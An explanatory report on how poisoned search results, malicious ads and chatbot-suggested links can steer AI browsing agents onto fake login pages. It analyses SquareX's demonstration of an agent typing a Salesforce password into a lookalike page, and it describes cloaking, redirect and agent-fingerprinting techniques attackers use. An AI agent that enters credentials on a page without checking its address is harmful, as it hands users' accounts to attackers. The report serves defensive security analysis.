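# Search-result poisoning and malicious search ads as a route to credential theft from AI browsing agents

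## How browsing agents search the web and log in for their users

A browsing agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user by reading web pages, clicking and typing in a browser. People use these agents to book tables, compare flights or fetch receipts, and many such tasks start with a search and require a login. For well over a decade, criminals have targeted human users doing the same things, buying ads or manipulating rankings to put fake login pages or malware at the top of search results. An agent that searches for its user sees the same results. If it opens a malicious one, the attacker may obtain a credential, meaning anything that grants access to an account, such as a password, a one-time code, or the session cookie a website uses to remember a login.

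### The agent loop

A browsing agent consists of a language model (the backbone model) that chooses the next action and software that operates the browser. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that such agents share. The software gathers the content of the current page and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue". The software carries it out, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. The model works out the route as it goes, unlike older automation scripts, which follow a route that a programmer fixed in advance.

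Suppose a user types "download last month's electricity bill". The model starts with that sentence and an empty tab, and proposes a search for the supplier's name. It then picks one of the search results, which opens a home page with a "My account" link that leads to a login form. The agent fills in the form, finds the list of bills and saves the latest. Throughout, the model has only the task, its own earlier steps, what it learned in training and whatever the software passes along about the page.

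Agents differ in what the software passes to the model. Some read the DOM, the browser's internal tree of a page's text, links, fields and buttons. Others work from screenshots, and many combine the two. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent with only the DOM can miss what a page shows as an image, including some advertisements. Browser Use, an open-source framework for building these agents, long gave its model a set of numbered page elements. Its *Available Tools* has commands to click an element by its number, type into a field or scroll. By default the framework also sent a screenshot with every step, according to Pydantic, a company whose own agent software can call it. The design has since changed. *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026), the notes to a November 2026 release, describes a model that writes short pieces of Python code, which run against Chrome and return their output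 to the model. The model can therefore do more in each turn, though the loop is the same.

Some developers add a check between the model's choice of an action and its execution. Under Google's instructions for its computer-use models, a proposed action can come with a safety decision, and the developer's software either executes the action or first asks the user to confirm it.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) divides an agent's tools into those that collect information and those that change something in the outside world. A browser does both, which is part of the problem, because a click can open a news article or submit a password.

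### Results pages and search APIs

An agent can search as a person does, by opening a search engine in the browser and reading the results page, including the ads. The example request in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* is to go to google.com and look up the weather in New York. *Getting Started with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use*, a developer's guide to an earlier Google model, lists a "search" action that opens the default search engine's homepage. The 0.x versions of Browser Use had a search command for DuckDuckGo, Google and Bing.

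The alternative is a search API, which lets a program send a query and get back data instead of a page. Anthropic's sample response for developers, to a query about Claude Shannon's birth date, contains an entry with a web address, a title, the page's content and its age. The sample has no field for advertisements. Anthropic's *Web search tool* offers this kind of search to its current Claude models. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, supports several such services, including Serper, which supplies Google results, and Brave, which has its own index.

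Browser Use now offers both. Zunic describes a search function that returns results straight to the model, but it is off by default, costs money per search, and does not work with a list of allowed sites. So an agent on default settings that needs to find a website must either open a search engine in the browser or go to an address the model remembers.

Two of the best-known consumer products are ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, and Gemini's auto browse, which can work inside the user's own Chrome. Neither OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* nor Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* specifies how the agent searches. Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use. By default, OpenAI has its agent ask permission before it visits a new site.

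The difference matters because a search API can return results without the ads that appear at the top of a results page. Those results can still include a malicious page that has risen in the unpaid ranking. To log in and fetch the electricity bill, the agent also has to open one of the links in a browser.

### How an agent comes to hold a login

Agents get access to accounts in several ways, which differ in whether the password or key ever enters the text or images that the model receives. A password that the model never sees can still be stolen, because software can type it into a fake page.

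The crudest way to let an agent log in is to write the password into the task. The model then receives the full password as part of its prompt. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

Developers can instead give the model a name for the secret and keep the value in the surrounding software. Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, written for the 0.x versions, describes a setup in which the model sees only a placeholder such as "x_pass", and the software enters the real password in the form after the model has answered. In version 1, the model similarly calls a typing function with the secret's name. Browser Use acknowledges that the password can still leak. If a field displays what the software types, the next screenshot will show the model the password, and code the model writes can read the stored values directly. A developer can restrict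 a secret to one domain, but without that restriction the agent can type it on any site.

Password managers can enter passwords so that the agent doesn't have to. With the user's permission, Google Password Manager signs Gemini in to a site, and Google says it does not share the password with Gemini. 1Password works similarly with Anthropic's Claude. The agent requests access, the user approves in the desktop app, and 1Password fills in the credentials, which it says never enter the model's context. Both descriptions come from the vendors. Whether a password manager also refuses to fill in a password on the wrong site depends on how strictly it ties each password to an origin (the scheme, host and port that browsers use to tell sites apart).

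In other products, users enter their login details themselves. When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a supported login page, it pauses and presents a secure form. The form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, and the model does not see them. A second OpenAI model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can view the address and a preview of the form. This lets the user check the page before entering a password, though someone who has delegated a task may not check carefully.

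An agent often doesn't need to log in because the user is already logged in through the browser. After a successful login, a website stores a session cookie in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. The model normally never sees the cookie, but the pages it opens load with the user logged in. Google notes that auto browse can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes both a built-in browser with its own separate state and a Chrome extension that works with the user's existing profile, cookies and open tabs. Browser Use can start a fresh browser, copy a Chrome profile or control the Chrome that the user has open. Separate browsers also accumulate logins over time. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, keeps a session for later tasks until it expires or the user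 clears it. Anthropic recommends running Claude in a browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

An agent may also reach an account without opening a web page. OpenAI and Google both let users connect services such as email or document storage, and OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app when one supports the task. These connections usually use an access token, a string that a service issues to one application after the user approves it. The software sends the token with each request, so the model ordinarily receives only the emails or files returned.

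Developers also tend to keep database passwords, cloud service keys and code repository tokens on their machines, in files or environment variables. Whether an agent can reach these depends largely on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish extensions in the user's own browser, which have access to its sessions and sometimes to local files; agents that start a clean browser on the user's computer, which begin without logins but can still reach the files; and agents on a remote machine, which start with neither. Browser Use withholds environment variables with names like KEY or TOKEN from the process that runs the model's code, but that code can still read any file the user can read. If the code prints a key from one of those files, the model receives it.

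### The vocabulary of the attack

Search-result poisoning is any manipulation that puts a malicious page where a searcher is likely to pick it. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026), an advertising-trade explainer on poisoned search engine results pages (SERPs), describes three ways to do this: manipulating the unpaid ranking, hijacking legitimate websites that already rank well, and buying advertisements under false pretences.

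SEO poisoning means manipulating the unpaid search ranking, often through a hijacked site. SEO stands for search engine optimisation, the ordinary practice of making a site rank higher. The non-profit MITRE has listed SEO poisoning in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack techniques, since September 2022. Malvertising means using paid advertisements to lead visitors to malicious pages; here the term refers to search ads. In December 2022 the FBI warned that criminals were buying such ads for domains that resembled those of real businesses, and that the ads appeared at the top of the results with little to distinguish them from ordinary entries.

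A phishing page imitates a trusted service to collect credentials or payment details. It usually sits on a lookalike domain, a web address the attacker chose because it resembles a real brand's, perhaps with an added word, a swapped letter or a different ending. In October 2026 the analytics engineer David Vallejo reported that a Google search for "cloud console", the control panel of Google's cloud service, had returned an ad leading toward a credential page on a lookalike domain. This case involved a paid ad rather than a poisoned search ranking, and Rijo notes that the paid route requires no hacking.

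### Deception and prompt injection

Fake login pages work differently from prompt injection, the subject of most research on attacks against browsing agents. In prompt injection, the attacker places new instructions in something the agent reads. Google's examples include an instruction to take private information from the user's email and post it on a public website. The user never asked for that, and the attack succeeds only if the agent drops the user's task or adds to it.

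Plain deception does not change the agent's task. For example, a user asks an agent to log in to Salesforce, the customer-database service. The agent searches for the login page, opens a copy of it on an attacker's domain, and enters the password there, still following the user's request.

Kim and colleagues' survey also distinguishes indirect prompt injection, in which the agent retrieves malicious instructions from a web page or document, from the injection of malicious data that contains no instructions, such as a malicious software package or false values for a payment. A copied login page fits the second category. OpenAI also lists phishing and prompt injection as separate risks that it tests for.

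The distinction matters because many defences look for foreign instructions. A filter that scans a copied login page will find the same "Email", "Password" and "Sign in" as on the real one. Training a model to ignore orders in web pages doesn't help either, because the copied page contains none. Google restricts Gemini to sites and actions relevant to the task, which should help against a planted command to forward the user's mail, but logging in is relevant when the user has asked for it. The sign that the page is fake is its address. Prompt injection doesn't need a fake site. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who can post a comment or review on a legitimate website, or buy an ad there.

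An attacker who controls a page can combine a convincing copy of a login form with planted text, such as a friendly note saying that the old login address no longer works. Shapira and colleagues tested what they call task-aligned injection, in which planted text poses as help with the agent's task rather than telling it to disregard its instructions. One example is a fake system note that recommends another website for a more complete analysis. Against four agents, among them Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator, they report success rates of 80 to 100 per cent across their attacks, which included password leakage. These rates show how often agents obeyed planted text, but not how often an agent would type a password into a copied login page without such text.

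## A worked example: an agent asked to log in to Salesforce

In June 2025 SquareX, a company that sells browser security software, showed an agent typing a user's Salesforce password into a fake login page. SquareX used Browser Use for the agent and presented the attack as simpler than prompt injection. *Browser AI Agents*, a SquareX blog post that the site Security Boulevard republished, covers the whole attack in five steps. It gives little detail, so it is easy to read too much into the result.

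### From the search to the stolen password

The user opened Browser Use's WebUI, a graphical front end for the framework, and asked the agent to log in to Salesforce and generate a sales pitch. Fernandez (2025), in *Browser AI agents are less security-savvy than you, research finds*, adds that the user supplied the credentials, so the agent had them before it opened any page. Apparently it did not have Salesforce's address, only the brand name and whatever the model had learned in training about where Salesforce customers sign in.

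The agent searched Google for "salesforce", and the phishing site came up first. Fernandez, who worked from SquareX's screenshots, describes the entry as a sponsored ad. A person could have noticed the ad label and the address shown with the result. The agent probably received both, as page text or in a screenshot. The label alone is weak evidence of phishing, because companies routinely buy ads for their own names.

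The agent clicked the first result and landed on a copy of the Salesforce login page. The address was its best sign that something was wrong. According to Fernandez, the address was "login-salesforce" followed by vercel.app, whereas Salesforce's own login pages are normally under salesforce.com. Vercel is a hosting company that lets customers choose the part of the address before vercel.app, so an address containing Salesforce's name might pass a quick glance. The security company Trend Micro notes that free hosting on services like Vercel makes phishing cheap to set up, and that addresses ending in vercel.app benefit from the host's credibility.

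The model almost certainly received this address as text. A copy of WebUI's prompt template on Hugging Face has a line for the current address, just above the list of page elements. A Browser Use system prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model) hosted on Glama also lists the current address as an input at every step, along with the open tabs and an optional screenshot. SquareX does not say which version it ran, so the exact wording may have differed.

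The system prompt puts the user's request above everything else and adds, "Make the user happy." It tells the model not to log in unless it has to, and not to try without credentials. The user had asked for a login and supplied the credentials, so neither rule prevented it. No rule tells the model to check that an address belongs to the company in the task. A model might do that unprompted, but this one entered the username and password without checking. The prompt also recommends filling in a field and pressing the submit button in a single step, so the model doesn't see the page again before the form is submitted.

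The fake site then redirected the agent to the real Salesforce, which asked it to log in again. This was another warning sign, since a successful login does not normally lead to a second login form at a different address. A person might assume they had mistyped their password. The agent logged in again and completed the task. The redirect helps the attacker because, without it, the agent might have reported a failure and the user might have investigated.

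In SquareX's scenario, the user does not watch the browser and hears from the agent only when the task is complete. Fernandez says the whole sequence took seconds, so even someone watching could have missed the fake page. Meanwhile, the attacker could log in to the account and copy customer data, or try the same password on the company's other services.

A common way of scoring browsing agents, by the share of tasks they complete, would also miss the theft, because the Salesforce run would count as a success. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025), for example, lists Browser Use first among seven agents on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on popular websites, with a success rate of 89.1 per cent.

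### What SquareX did not report

SquareX does not name the backbone model, and the framework doesn't identify it, because Browser Use lists WebUI as compatible with models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, among others. These models could differ a lot in how often they detect a wrong address. The model SquareX used is also more than a year old.

SquareX also doesn't say how many times it ran the test. It describes one run and says that other phishing and identity attacks led to "similar results", but gives no count of attempts or failures. Its webinar page mentions a study of agents' security awareness without giving a method or figures, and its landing page repeats the case beside a form for requesting a product trial. In an interview with IT Brew, SquareX's Audrey Adeline stressed that an agent has the same access as its user, but she gave no success rate. The press coverage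 adds little. TechRadar's *Thousands of organizations have a new unexpected employee onboard*, for example, repeats SquareX's claims without new tests.

The lack of a human comparison matters more, because SquareX's headline claim depends on one. *SquareX Reveals that Employees are No Longer the Weakest Link* (2025), a company press release carried by CPO Magazine, claims that agents are more likely than employees to fall for attacks, but it reports no test of employees. The claim is based on SquareX's view that a person would probably have noticed the address. Some people would have, but criminals buy these ads because enough people do not. Without showing the same results page to a group of employees, there is no way to tell whether agents or employees do worse.

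It is also unclear whether anyone bought the ad. SquareX writes only that the fake site came first "via a malvertising campaign". It gives no advertiser account, dates or spending, and does not claim that Google approved the ad. Fernandez calls the attack simulated, yet writes that cybercriminals paid for the ad, and offers no evidence of a payment. A staged results page seems more likely, because a live ad for a working phishing page would have put real Salesforce customers at risk, and it's easy to alter a results page on one's own computer. This is a guess, but nothing SquareX has published rules it out.

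In the 0.x versions of Browser Use, a developer could tie a password to one domain and limit the whole browser to a list of allowed sites. The documentation advised against giving the agent login credentials at all, and suggested logging in beforehand and reusing the cookies. SquareX does not mention any of these precautions. A working list of allowed sites would have stopped the agent from opening the fake page, although Mudryi and colleagues had found a way around the list in one version a month earlier. They also warned that the open-source version was not meant for production use as it stood. SquareX may therefore have shown what happens with a bare installation. Some companies surely run one, but the result is weak evidence of how a carefully configured installation would behave.

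The Salesforce case is even weaker evidence about products with a different design. SquareX names OpenAI's Operator as a popular browsing agent and dates its announcement to September 2024, but OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which gives that date, also explains that Operator asks the user to take over the browser when a site needs a password. If that had worked as intended here, Operator would have stopped at the fake form and left the typing to the user.

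SquareX's post ends with a pitch for its browser extension, and in February 2026 the security company Zscaler (2026) announced that it had bought SquareX. A vendor has more reason to publish a successful run than any failed ones. The demonstration may still be accurate, since an agent that has a password and an order to log in could well behave this way, and the steps are simple enough for someone else to reproduce with a test page.

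### Three probabilities

How worried to be depends on how often this would happen in ordinary use. Take a single task in which an agent searches for a site and has to log in. For the attack to work, three things must happen in order, and the chance of theft is the product of their probabilities:

P(theft) = P(malicious result shown) × P(agent opens it, given shown) × P(agent releases a usable credential, given opened)

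The second probability is conditional on a malicious result appearing in the search, and the third on the agent opening one. Multiplying the probabilities follows the chain rule, which does not assume that the steps are independent.

The first factor depends mostly on the attacker and the search engine. It rises when criminals buy more ads or push more pages up the unpaid rankings, and falls when the search engine catches them. It is also lower for an agent whose search API returns no ads. In SquareX's run it was effectively 1, because the malicious result was already at the top of the page.

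The second factor is whether the agent picks the malicious result once it is on the page. This depends on the result's position, how convincing its text and address look, which model the agent uses, and how the task is worded. If the user gives Salesforce's exact address, the agent may not need to search. SquareX's agent took the first result, but SquareX's account does not include the model's reasoning, so we can't tell whether the model compared the results or simply clicked on the top one.

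The third factor covers everything from the agent's arrival on the fake page to the attacker obtaining a usable credential. The agent must have access to a credential, fail to recognise the page as fake, and submit the credential. A password alone may not be enough if the account also requires a one-time code. Some phishing kits get around this by relaying the login between the victim and the real site as it happens. Dataconomy's *Browser attacks target third party apps like Salesforce* (2025) reports that such kits defeat most forms of multi-factor login. SquareX does not mention multi-factor login, so its run shows that the agent gave away a password, but not that the password would have opened an account with that protection.

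Product design can change this factor as much as the model's judgement can. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive data among the things Claude may not do, so an agent that follows the rule will not type the password itself. Before typing a password tied to one domain, the current version of Browser Use checks that domain against the address of the frame (the page or embedded part of a page) that would receive it. If the software cannot establish that address, it does not type the password. For a product that hands the login to the user, as Operator did, an estimate has to include the chance that the user is fooled.

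"Credential" is used broadly here, so the same formula covers an agent that approves a malicious app's access to an account, as in SquareX's other case, which involved a file-sharing service. The formula does not cover an agent that skips the search and goes to an address from the model's memory, which has its own risks. IT Brew cites research by the security firm Netcraft in which language models, asked for login addresses, gave the correct site 66 per cent of the time. Another 29 per cent of the addresses were unregistered, parked or without active content, and an attacker could register the unclaimed ones.

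The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much the first factor matters. Suppose a malicious result appears in one search in 1,000, the agent opens it half the time, and half of those visits give the attacker a usable password. The chance of theft is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000 tasks. A company whose agents carry out 100,000 such tasks would expect about 25 thefts. If a researcher puts the malicious result on the page every time, the same agent loses the password in one run out of four. This rate is a thousand times higher because the researcher has guaranteed that the malicious result appears.

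SquareX's run does not establish even the second figure. If the company ran the test once, an agent with a 5 per cent chance of failing would produce that result one time in 20, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the run rules out only failure rates below 5 per cent. If SquareX ran the test 100 times and published the only run in which the attack worked, the observed rate would be 1 per cent, and the post would look the same. Without the number of attempts, the run shows only that an agent in this setup can open the malicious result and give up the password.

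If SquareX staged the results page, its run provides no evidence about the first factor. That evidence has to come from real cases, such as the cloud console ad that Vallejo reported. Together with the run, and assuming that at least some accounts accept a password alone, these cases support the conclusion that the chance of theft is above zero, but not any particular estimate of it.

Getting a number requires measuring all three factors in a way that lets them be combined. An experiment that places an agent directly on a fake login page doesn't measure which search result the agent would choose. An agent that avoids the clumsier fakes in the search results will mostly open convincing ones, so it may enter the password more often on the pages it opens than a test with randomly chosen fakes would suggest. Multiplying one model's click rate by another model's password rate can mislead, because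 the model that clicks most readily may also be the one that enters a password most readily.

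## How malicious pages reach the top of search results

Attackers can get a fake login page in front of an agent by buying a search ad, pushing the page up the unpaid ranking, or relying on an AI assistant to recommend it. Ads are the most direct route because the search engine auctions the top spots on the results page.

### The auction for the top position

Google runs a new ad auction for every search, with separate auctions for the top of the page and for other positions. Advertisers choose their keywords in advance. When someone searches, Google collects the ads whose keywords match, drops those that target another country or have failed review, and ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank. Only ads with a high enough score can appear.

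The score starts from the bid, which is the most an advertiser will pay for a click. Google adjusts it for the quality of the ad and its landing page, for extras such as a phone number, and for the context of the search, including the searcher's location, device and exact words. An advertiser with a more relevant ad can therefore beat a higher bid. Adjusting for quality probably does little to hold back impostors, since a page copied from the brand's site has the same text and layout and should look about as relevant. Google's list of ranking factors doesn't include whether the advertiser owns the brand. Ad review and advertiser verification, which are separate from the auction, are meant to check that.

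A brand's unpaid listing does not compete in the ad auction, so if Salesforce bought no ad for the search "salesforce", an impostor's ad with a good enough score could appear above Salesforce's own site. If Salesforce did bid, the impostor would have to outrank its ad, but a criminal who expects to steal a company's customer database can afford to pay a lot per click.

Google's *Trademarks* policy doesn't close this gap either. It lets advertisers use another company's trademark as a keyword and in the main part of the displayed web address. Google restricts misleading uses in the ad itself, but the trademark owner has to complain first. The keyword rule lets a shop that sells a brand's shoes, for example, reach people who search for that brand.

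Some of these ads target searches that an agent might run. According to Rijo, the security firm ReliaQuest reported in May 2025 that employees who used their phones to search for their company's payroll portal had followed sponsored links to a fake Microsoft login page. The thieves then used the stolen passwords to change where the employees' wages were paid. An agent asked to download a payslip could easily start with the same search.

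### The address in the ad and the page behind it

A search ad can involve three addresses. The display URL is the one the searcher sees, and the final URL is the landing page the advertiser has declared to Google. The advertiser can also add a tracking link, which records the click and then forwards the browser to the landing page. Google's *Destination requirements* policy requires the display and final URLs to share a domain and the tracking link to lead to the same content as the final URL. If every advertiser followed these rules, an ad showing salesforce.com would always lead to salesforce.com.

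The tracking link is a weak point because whoever runs the tracking server decides where each click goes, and can change the destination after Google has reviewed the ad. In December 2022 the risk consultancy Kroll (2022) tried this with a tracking link on a separate domain, and the click went to a third domain while the ad still showed the domain of the declared landing page. Kroll thought criminals had used the same method with ads for gimp.org, the real site of a free image editor.

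Kroll's test is almost four years old, and Google may have closed that gap. Google's *Abusing the ad network* policy lists as a violation the use of click trackers that redirect people to malicious sites. But Malwarebytes' *Malvertising via brand impersonation is back again* describes a similar problem, in which ads showed Amazon's official address but linked to an unrelated one, such as a shortened address or a newly registered domain. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, points out that many outside sellers legitimately advertise their Amazon pages, so Google can't simply restrict ads for amazon.com to Amazon itself.

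Google also announced that it would relax its redirect rule in mid-2026. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a landing page may now send visitors to a different domain in some cases, if Google has approved this beforehand. The change probably helps few attackers, since they would need Google's approval, but a redirect to another domain no longer proves that an ad breaks the rules.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study that tests agents on rebuilt scam sites, describes a redirect of this kind in a live ad from 2026. The ad was a sponsored Google listing for a television on wheels, priced at A$124.25. Its landing page, on a .shop domain, showed the same television at the same price. About a second later, the page redirected the browser to another domain, where a shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI offered the television for $86.53. The shop displayed fake scarcity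 counters and four "certifications" that no organisation had issued.

ALDI's real Australian site is aldi.com.au, and the chain sells no such television. This information appeared in Google's own AI Overview, the generated summary that can accompany search results, but Google ran the ad anyway. Wu and colleagues do not explain how it passed review. The reviewing software may have checked only the first page, which did not yet mention ALDI. The scam was designed to collect payments, but the same redirect could lead to a fake login page that steals passwords.

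An agent therefore cannot rely on the address shown in an ad. It must check the address again once the page has finished loading, and in the ALDI case a check within the first second would still have been too early.

### How malicious ads pass review

Google's ad review depends on seeing the page that a customer would see. Cloaking defeats this by showing the reviewer a harmless page and the customer the phishing page. Google forbids cloaking and requires advertisers to let its review crawler, AdsBot, load their landing pages. But AdsBot identifies itself in its user agent, a line of text that browsers and crawlers send to websites, so a dishonest site can recognise it. Google even explains how advertisers can imitate AdsBot by changing their browser's user agent, which helps honest advertisers find out why a page failed review. Google presumably has less conspicuous ways of checking too.

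Criminals can use a ready-made service for cloaking. *1Campaign* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service of that name that gets malicious ads through Google's screening, filters out security researchers and sends the remaining visitors to phishing pages or to sites that drain cryptocurrency wallets. Kelley, who works for the security company Varonis, says the developer has maintained the service for more than three years, which would mean that any changes Google made in that time have not shut it down.

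Malwarebytes found a more elaborate filter behind fake ads for the text editor Notepad++, as reported in The Hans India's *Malvertisers targeting users searching for popular software via Google Ads*. The attackers' site first filtered out bots and unwanted network addresses. It then checked whether the visitor was on a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind researchers use to open suspicious files safely. The site sent visitors on virtual machines to the genuine Notepad++ site and gave everyone else a unique identifier and a download that worked only for a limited time. As a result, a researcher who followed up a victim's complaint could easily have found nothing wrong.

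Cloaking hides the page, but Google also verifies advertisers by requiring legal documents that show their name and location. Verification did not stop the ad described in 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*. In 2026 a reader, Dan Foley, searched Google for "github plugin claude code" because he wanted to connect Anthropic's coding tool to his GitHub account. The top result was an ad titled "Install Claude Code - Claude Code Docs", which led to a copy of Anthropic's documentation hosted on Squarespace, a web hosting company.

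The copy had the same design and branding as the original, but its installation instructions included a different command for Mac users to paste into their terminal, with the download address disguised. Foley decoded the address, which pointed to another site that the malware database ThreatFox had recently linked to an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords and other credentials. Google's ad records listed the advertiser as a verified company in Bulgaria. After Foley reported the ad, Google removed it and suspended the account.

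404 Media does not establish whether the Bulgarian company bought the ad or someone else had taken over its account. Verification would offer little protection against a takeover, because it shows who registered an account, not who is using it. A hijacked account would also have a history of legitimate ads and paid bills. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that Google's models use payment history and past account activity as signals, so an ad from such an account may well be less likely to be flagged than the same ad from a new one.

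Attackers can also get an ad without accessing the advertiser's account. ITPro's *Warning issued over “inadvertent” spread of malvertising on Google Dynamic Search Ads* describes a case, investigated by Malwarebytes, in which someone hacked a legitimate business's website. The business used Dynamic Search Ads, which Google generates from the content of the advertiser's site, and Google appears to have generated an ad from the hacked content. Because the advertiser was honest and the ad led to the address it displayed, neither verifying the advertiser nor comparing the addresses would have caught it.

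The address can be genuine even when the attacker buys the ad. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) describes a search for how to clear disk space on a Mac. The top sponsored result displayed ChatGPT's real address and led to its real site, where following the neat instructions on a page would have installed a Mac infostealer. The security firm Huntress had discovered the technique. ChatGPT hosts user-created content, so anyone can put a page on a domain that people trust.

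Digital Trends' *A fake ChatGPT model on the official website is tricking users* summarises a variant that Huntress reported in September 2026. Attackers had made a custom version of ChatGPT named "Plus 5.6" and bought Google ads for it. It answered every message by saying that the main service had limited availability and pointing to a "backup domain", where a fake security check told the visitor to run a command that installed malware. Huntress tied at least 40 incidents to the campaign. Island, which makes a business browser, found an earlier and larger version between late May and August, with hundreds of ad placements. The ads led to chatgpt.com, so an agent that checked only the ad's destination domain would have accepted all of these pages.

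### Pages that rise in the unpaid ranking

An agent that searches through an API may never receive these ads, but it still depends on the unpaid ranking. Search engines rank pages partly by how well their text matches the query and partly by the site's reputation. Attackers can improve the match by keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with common search terms. That alone is unlikely to lift a new site above Salesforce's own for "salesforce login", so many attackers exploit the reputation of an established site.

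Attackers usually get a malicious page to the top of search results by hacking someone else's website. Rijo lists four forms of hacking that Google recognises: adding code, adding whole pages, altering existing content and redirecting visitors. Added pages benefit from the domain's ranking history, and the owner often doesn't notice them. In 2021 the security company Sophos analysed Gootloader, an operation that had about 400 hacked servers in use at any one time. One belonged to a Canadian medical practice whose site ranked first on Google for a particular kind of real estate agreement.

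Gootloader combined the borrowed ranking with cloaking. Its code checked the visitor's user agent and the referrer, a header that identifies the page the visitor came from. First-time visitors from Google saw a fake message board that repeated their search terms and offered a download from a supposed administrator. Everyone else saw filler text. An agent that directly opens a link from a search API may not send a Google referrer, so Gootloader might have shown it only the filler, whereas an agent that clicks a Google result in an ordinary browser looks much more like the intended victim.

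This method works well for narrow queries because few other pages compete for them. In 2024 Sophos found a Gootloader page ranking first for a question about whether Australians need a licence to own a Bengal cat. Fake login pages are harder to rank, since most searches for a login page include a brand name and the brand's own site normally ranks well. Even so, in January 2026 China's national computer emergency team and the security firm ThreatBook described a group that had pushed fake installers for Chrome and Notepad++ to the top of Bing's results. According to them, the group infected about 277,800 machines in China over two weeks in December 2025.

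Attackers can also open an account with a reputable host, which is easier than hacking a site. Examples include Google Sites and Vercel, which hosted the fake Salesforce login page. Search engines don't disclose how much a new page benefits from its host's reputation, but attackers evidently find such hosts useful. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* mentions more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for publishing documentation, many of which imitated product guides for cryptocurrency users.

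### Addresses from AI assistants

Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and takedown services, was mainly interested in what happens when people ask a language model for an address instead of searching. In 2025 it asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, with plain requests such as "I lost my bookmark. Can you tell me the website to login to [brand]?" Over several rounds the model gave 131 different hostnames, which belonged to 97 domains:

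| What the domain was | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The brand's own | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or without active content | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated, legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

These percentages, which IT Brew quoted, are shares of the distinct domains the model gave, regardless of how often it gave each one. They don't mean that the model was right 66 per cent of the time, although Netcraft also describes them that way. If the model gave a bank's real domain in 99 answers and an invented one in the hundredth, Netcraft's method would count one correct domain and one wrong one, for a score of 50 per cent. The share of wrong answers could therefore be well below 34 per cent, but Netcraft does not report it.

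None of the 33 wrong domains was a phishing site at the time, but an attacker could ask the model the same questions and register the unclaimed domains it gives. Netcraft found that smaller brands such as credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global ones, probably because less about them appears in the training data. The model is also old now, and an assistant that looks up addresses on the web has less need to guess.

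When Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the first link led to a copy of the bank's site hosted on Google Sites. The real site appeared further down. Netcraft attributes this to AI rather than to manipulated rankings, but doesn't show how Perplexity chose the page. Perplexity draws on live web pages, so an ordinary poisoned search ranking could have contributed. This is also a single example, and Netcraft doesn't say how many questions it asked before finding it.

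More recent reports confirm that such links still turn up. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites*, a press release from September 2026, describes 30 days of monitoring ChatGPT's answers. ESET, which makes security software, found links to fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages, as well as malicious scripts that ChatGPT had either written or referred to. ESET says this happened "routinely" but doesn't give the number of links or answers, so the rate is unknown.

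In its data for February 2026, Trend Micro found at least 422 cases in which ChatGPT or Gemini had led someone to a dangerous site, including phishing and malware sites. ChatGPT often adds a label to the links it gives, which lets a security company see where a visitor came from. Trend Micro could not see what the users had asked, and we can't calculate how often these visits occur without the number of harmless ones.

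The company Podqi measured how often chatbots included risky sites in their answers, but for shops rather than login pages. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy the brand and what its regional websites were. Perplexity included a risky site in 15 per cent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 per cent and Gemini in 4 per cent. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it as a place to shop and 9 per cent warned against it. Podqi counted shops with knockoff products as risky, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to produce bad answers, so the rate for everyday shopping could be lower. The figures are an even weaker guide to requests for a large bank's login page.

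Fake shops seem to get into chatbot answers much as they get into search results. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found clones of two British retailers' shops in ChatGPT's shopping results, according to TechSpot. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes ChatGPT recommendations drawn from hacked sites and from expired charity domains that had become gambling sites. Microsoft has seen chatbots recommend fake download sites for computer utilities. In its reply to Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledged "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results.

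A results page lists several entries, each with an address and a snippet, and the real bank's site is usually among them. A chatbot's answer leaves out much of this information. If an agent's search tool returns only one recommended link, the agent has nothing to compare it with.

### Recognising an agent

A site that can tell reviewers from customers may also be able to tell agents from people. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Websites can combine details of a visitor's browser, such as its screen size, fonts and plugins, into a fingerprint. People's fingerprints vary a great deal, but many agents use the same few automation tools, which leave traces. Some of these tools set a browser property that indicates automated control. Agents may also be recognisable because they fill in a form instantly or connect from a data centre, and some companies publish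 details that let websites identify their agents.

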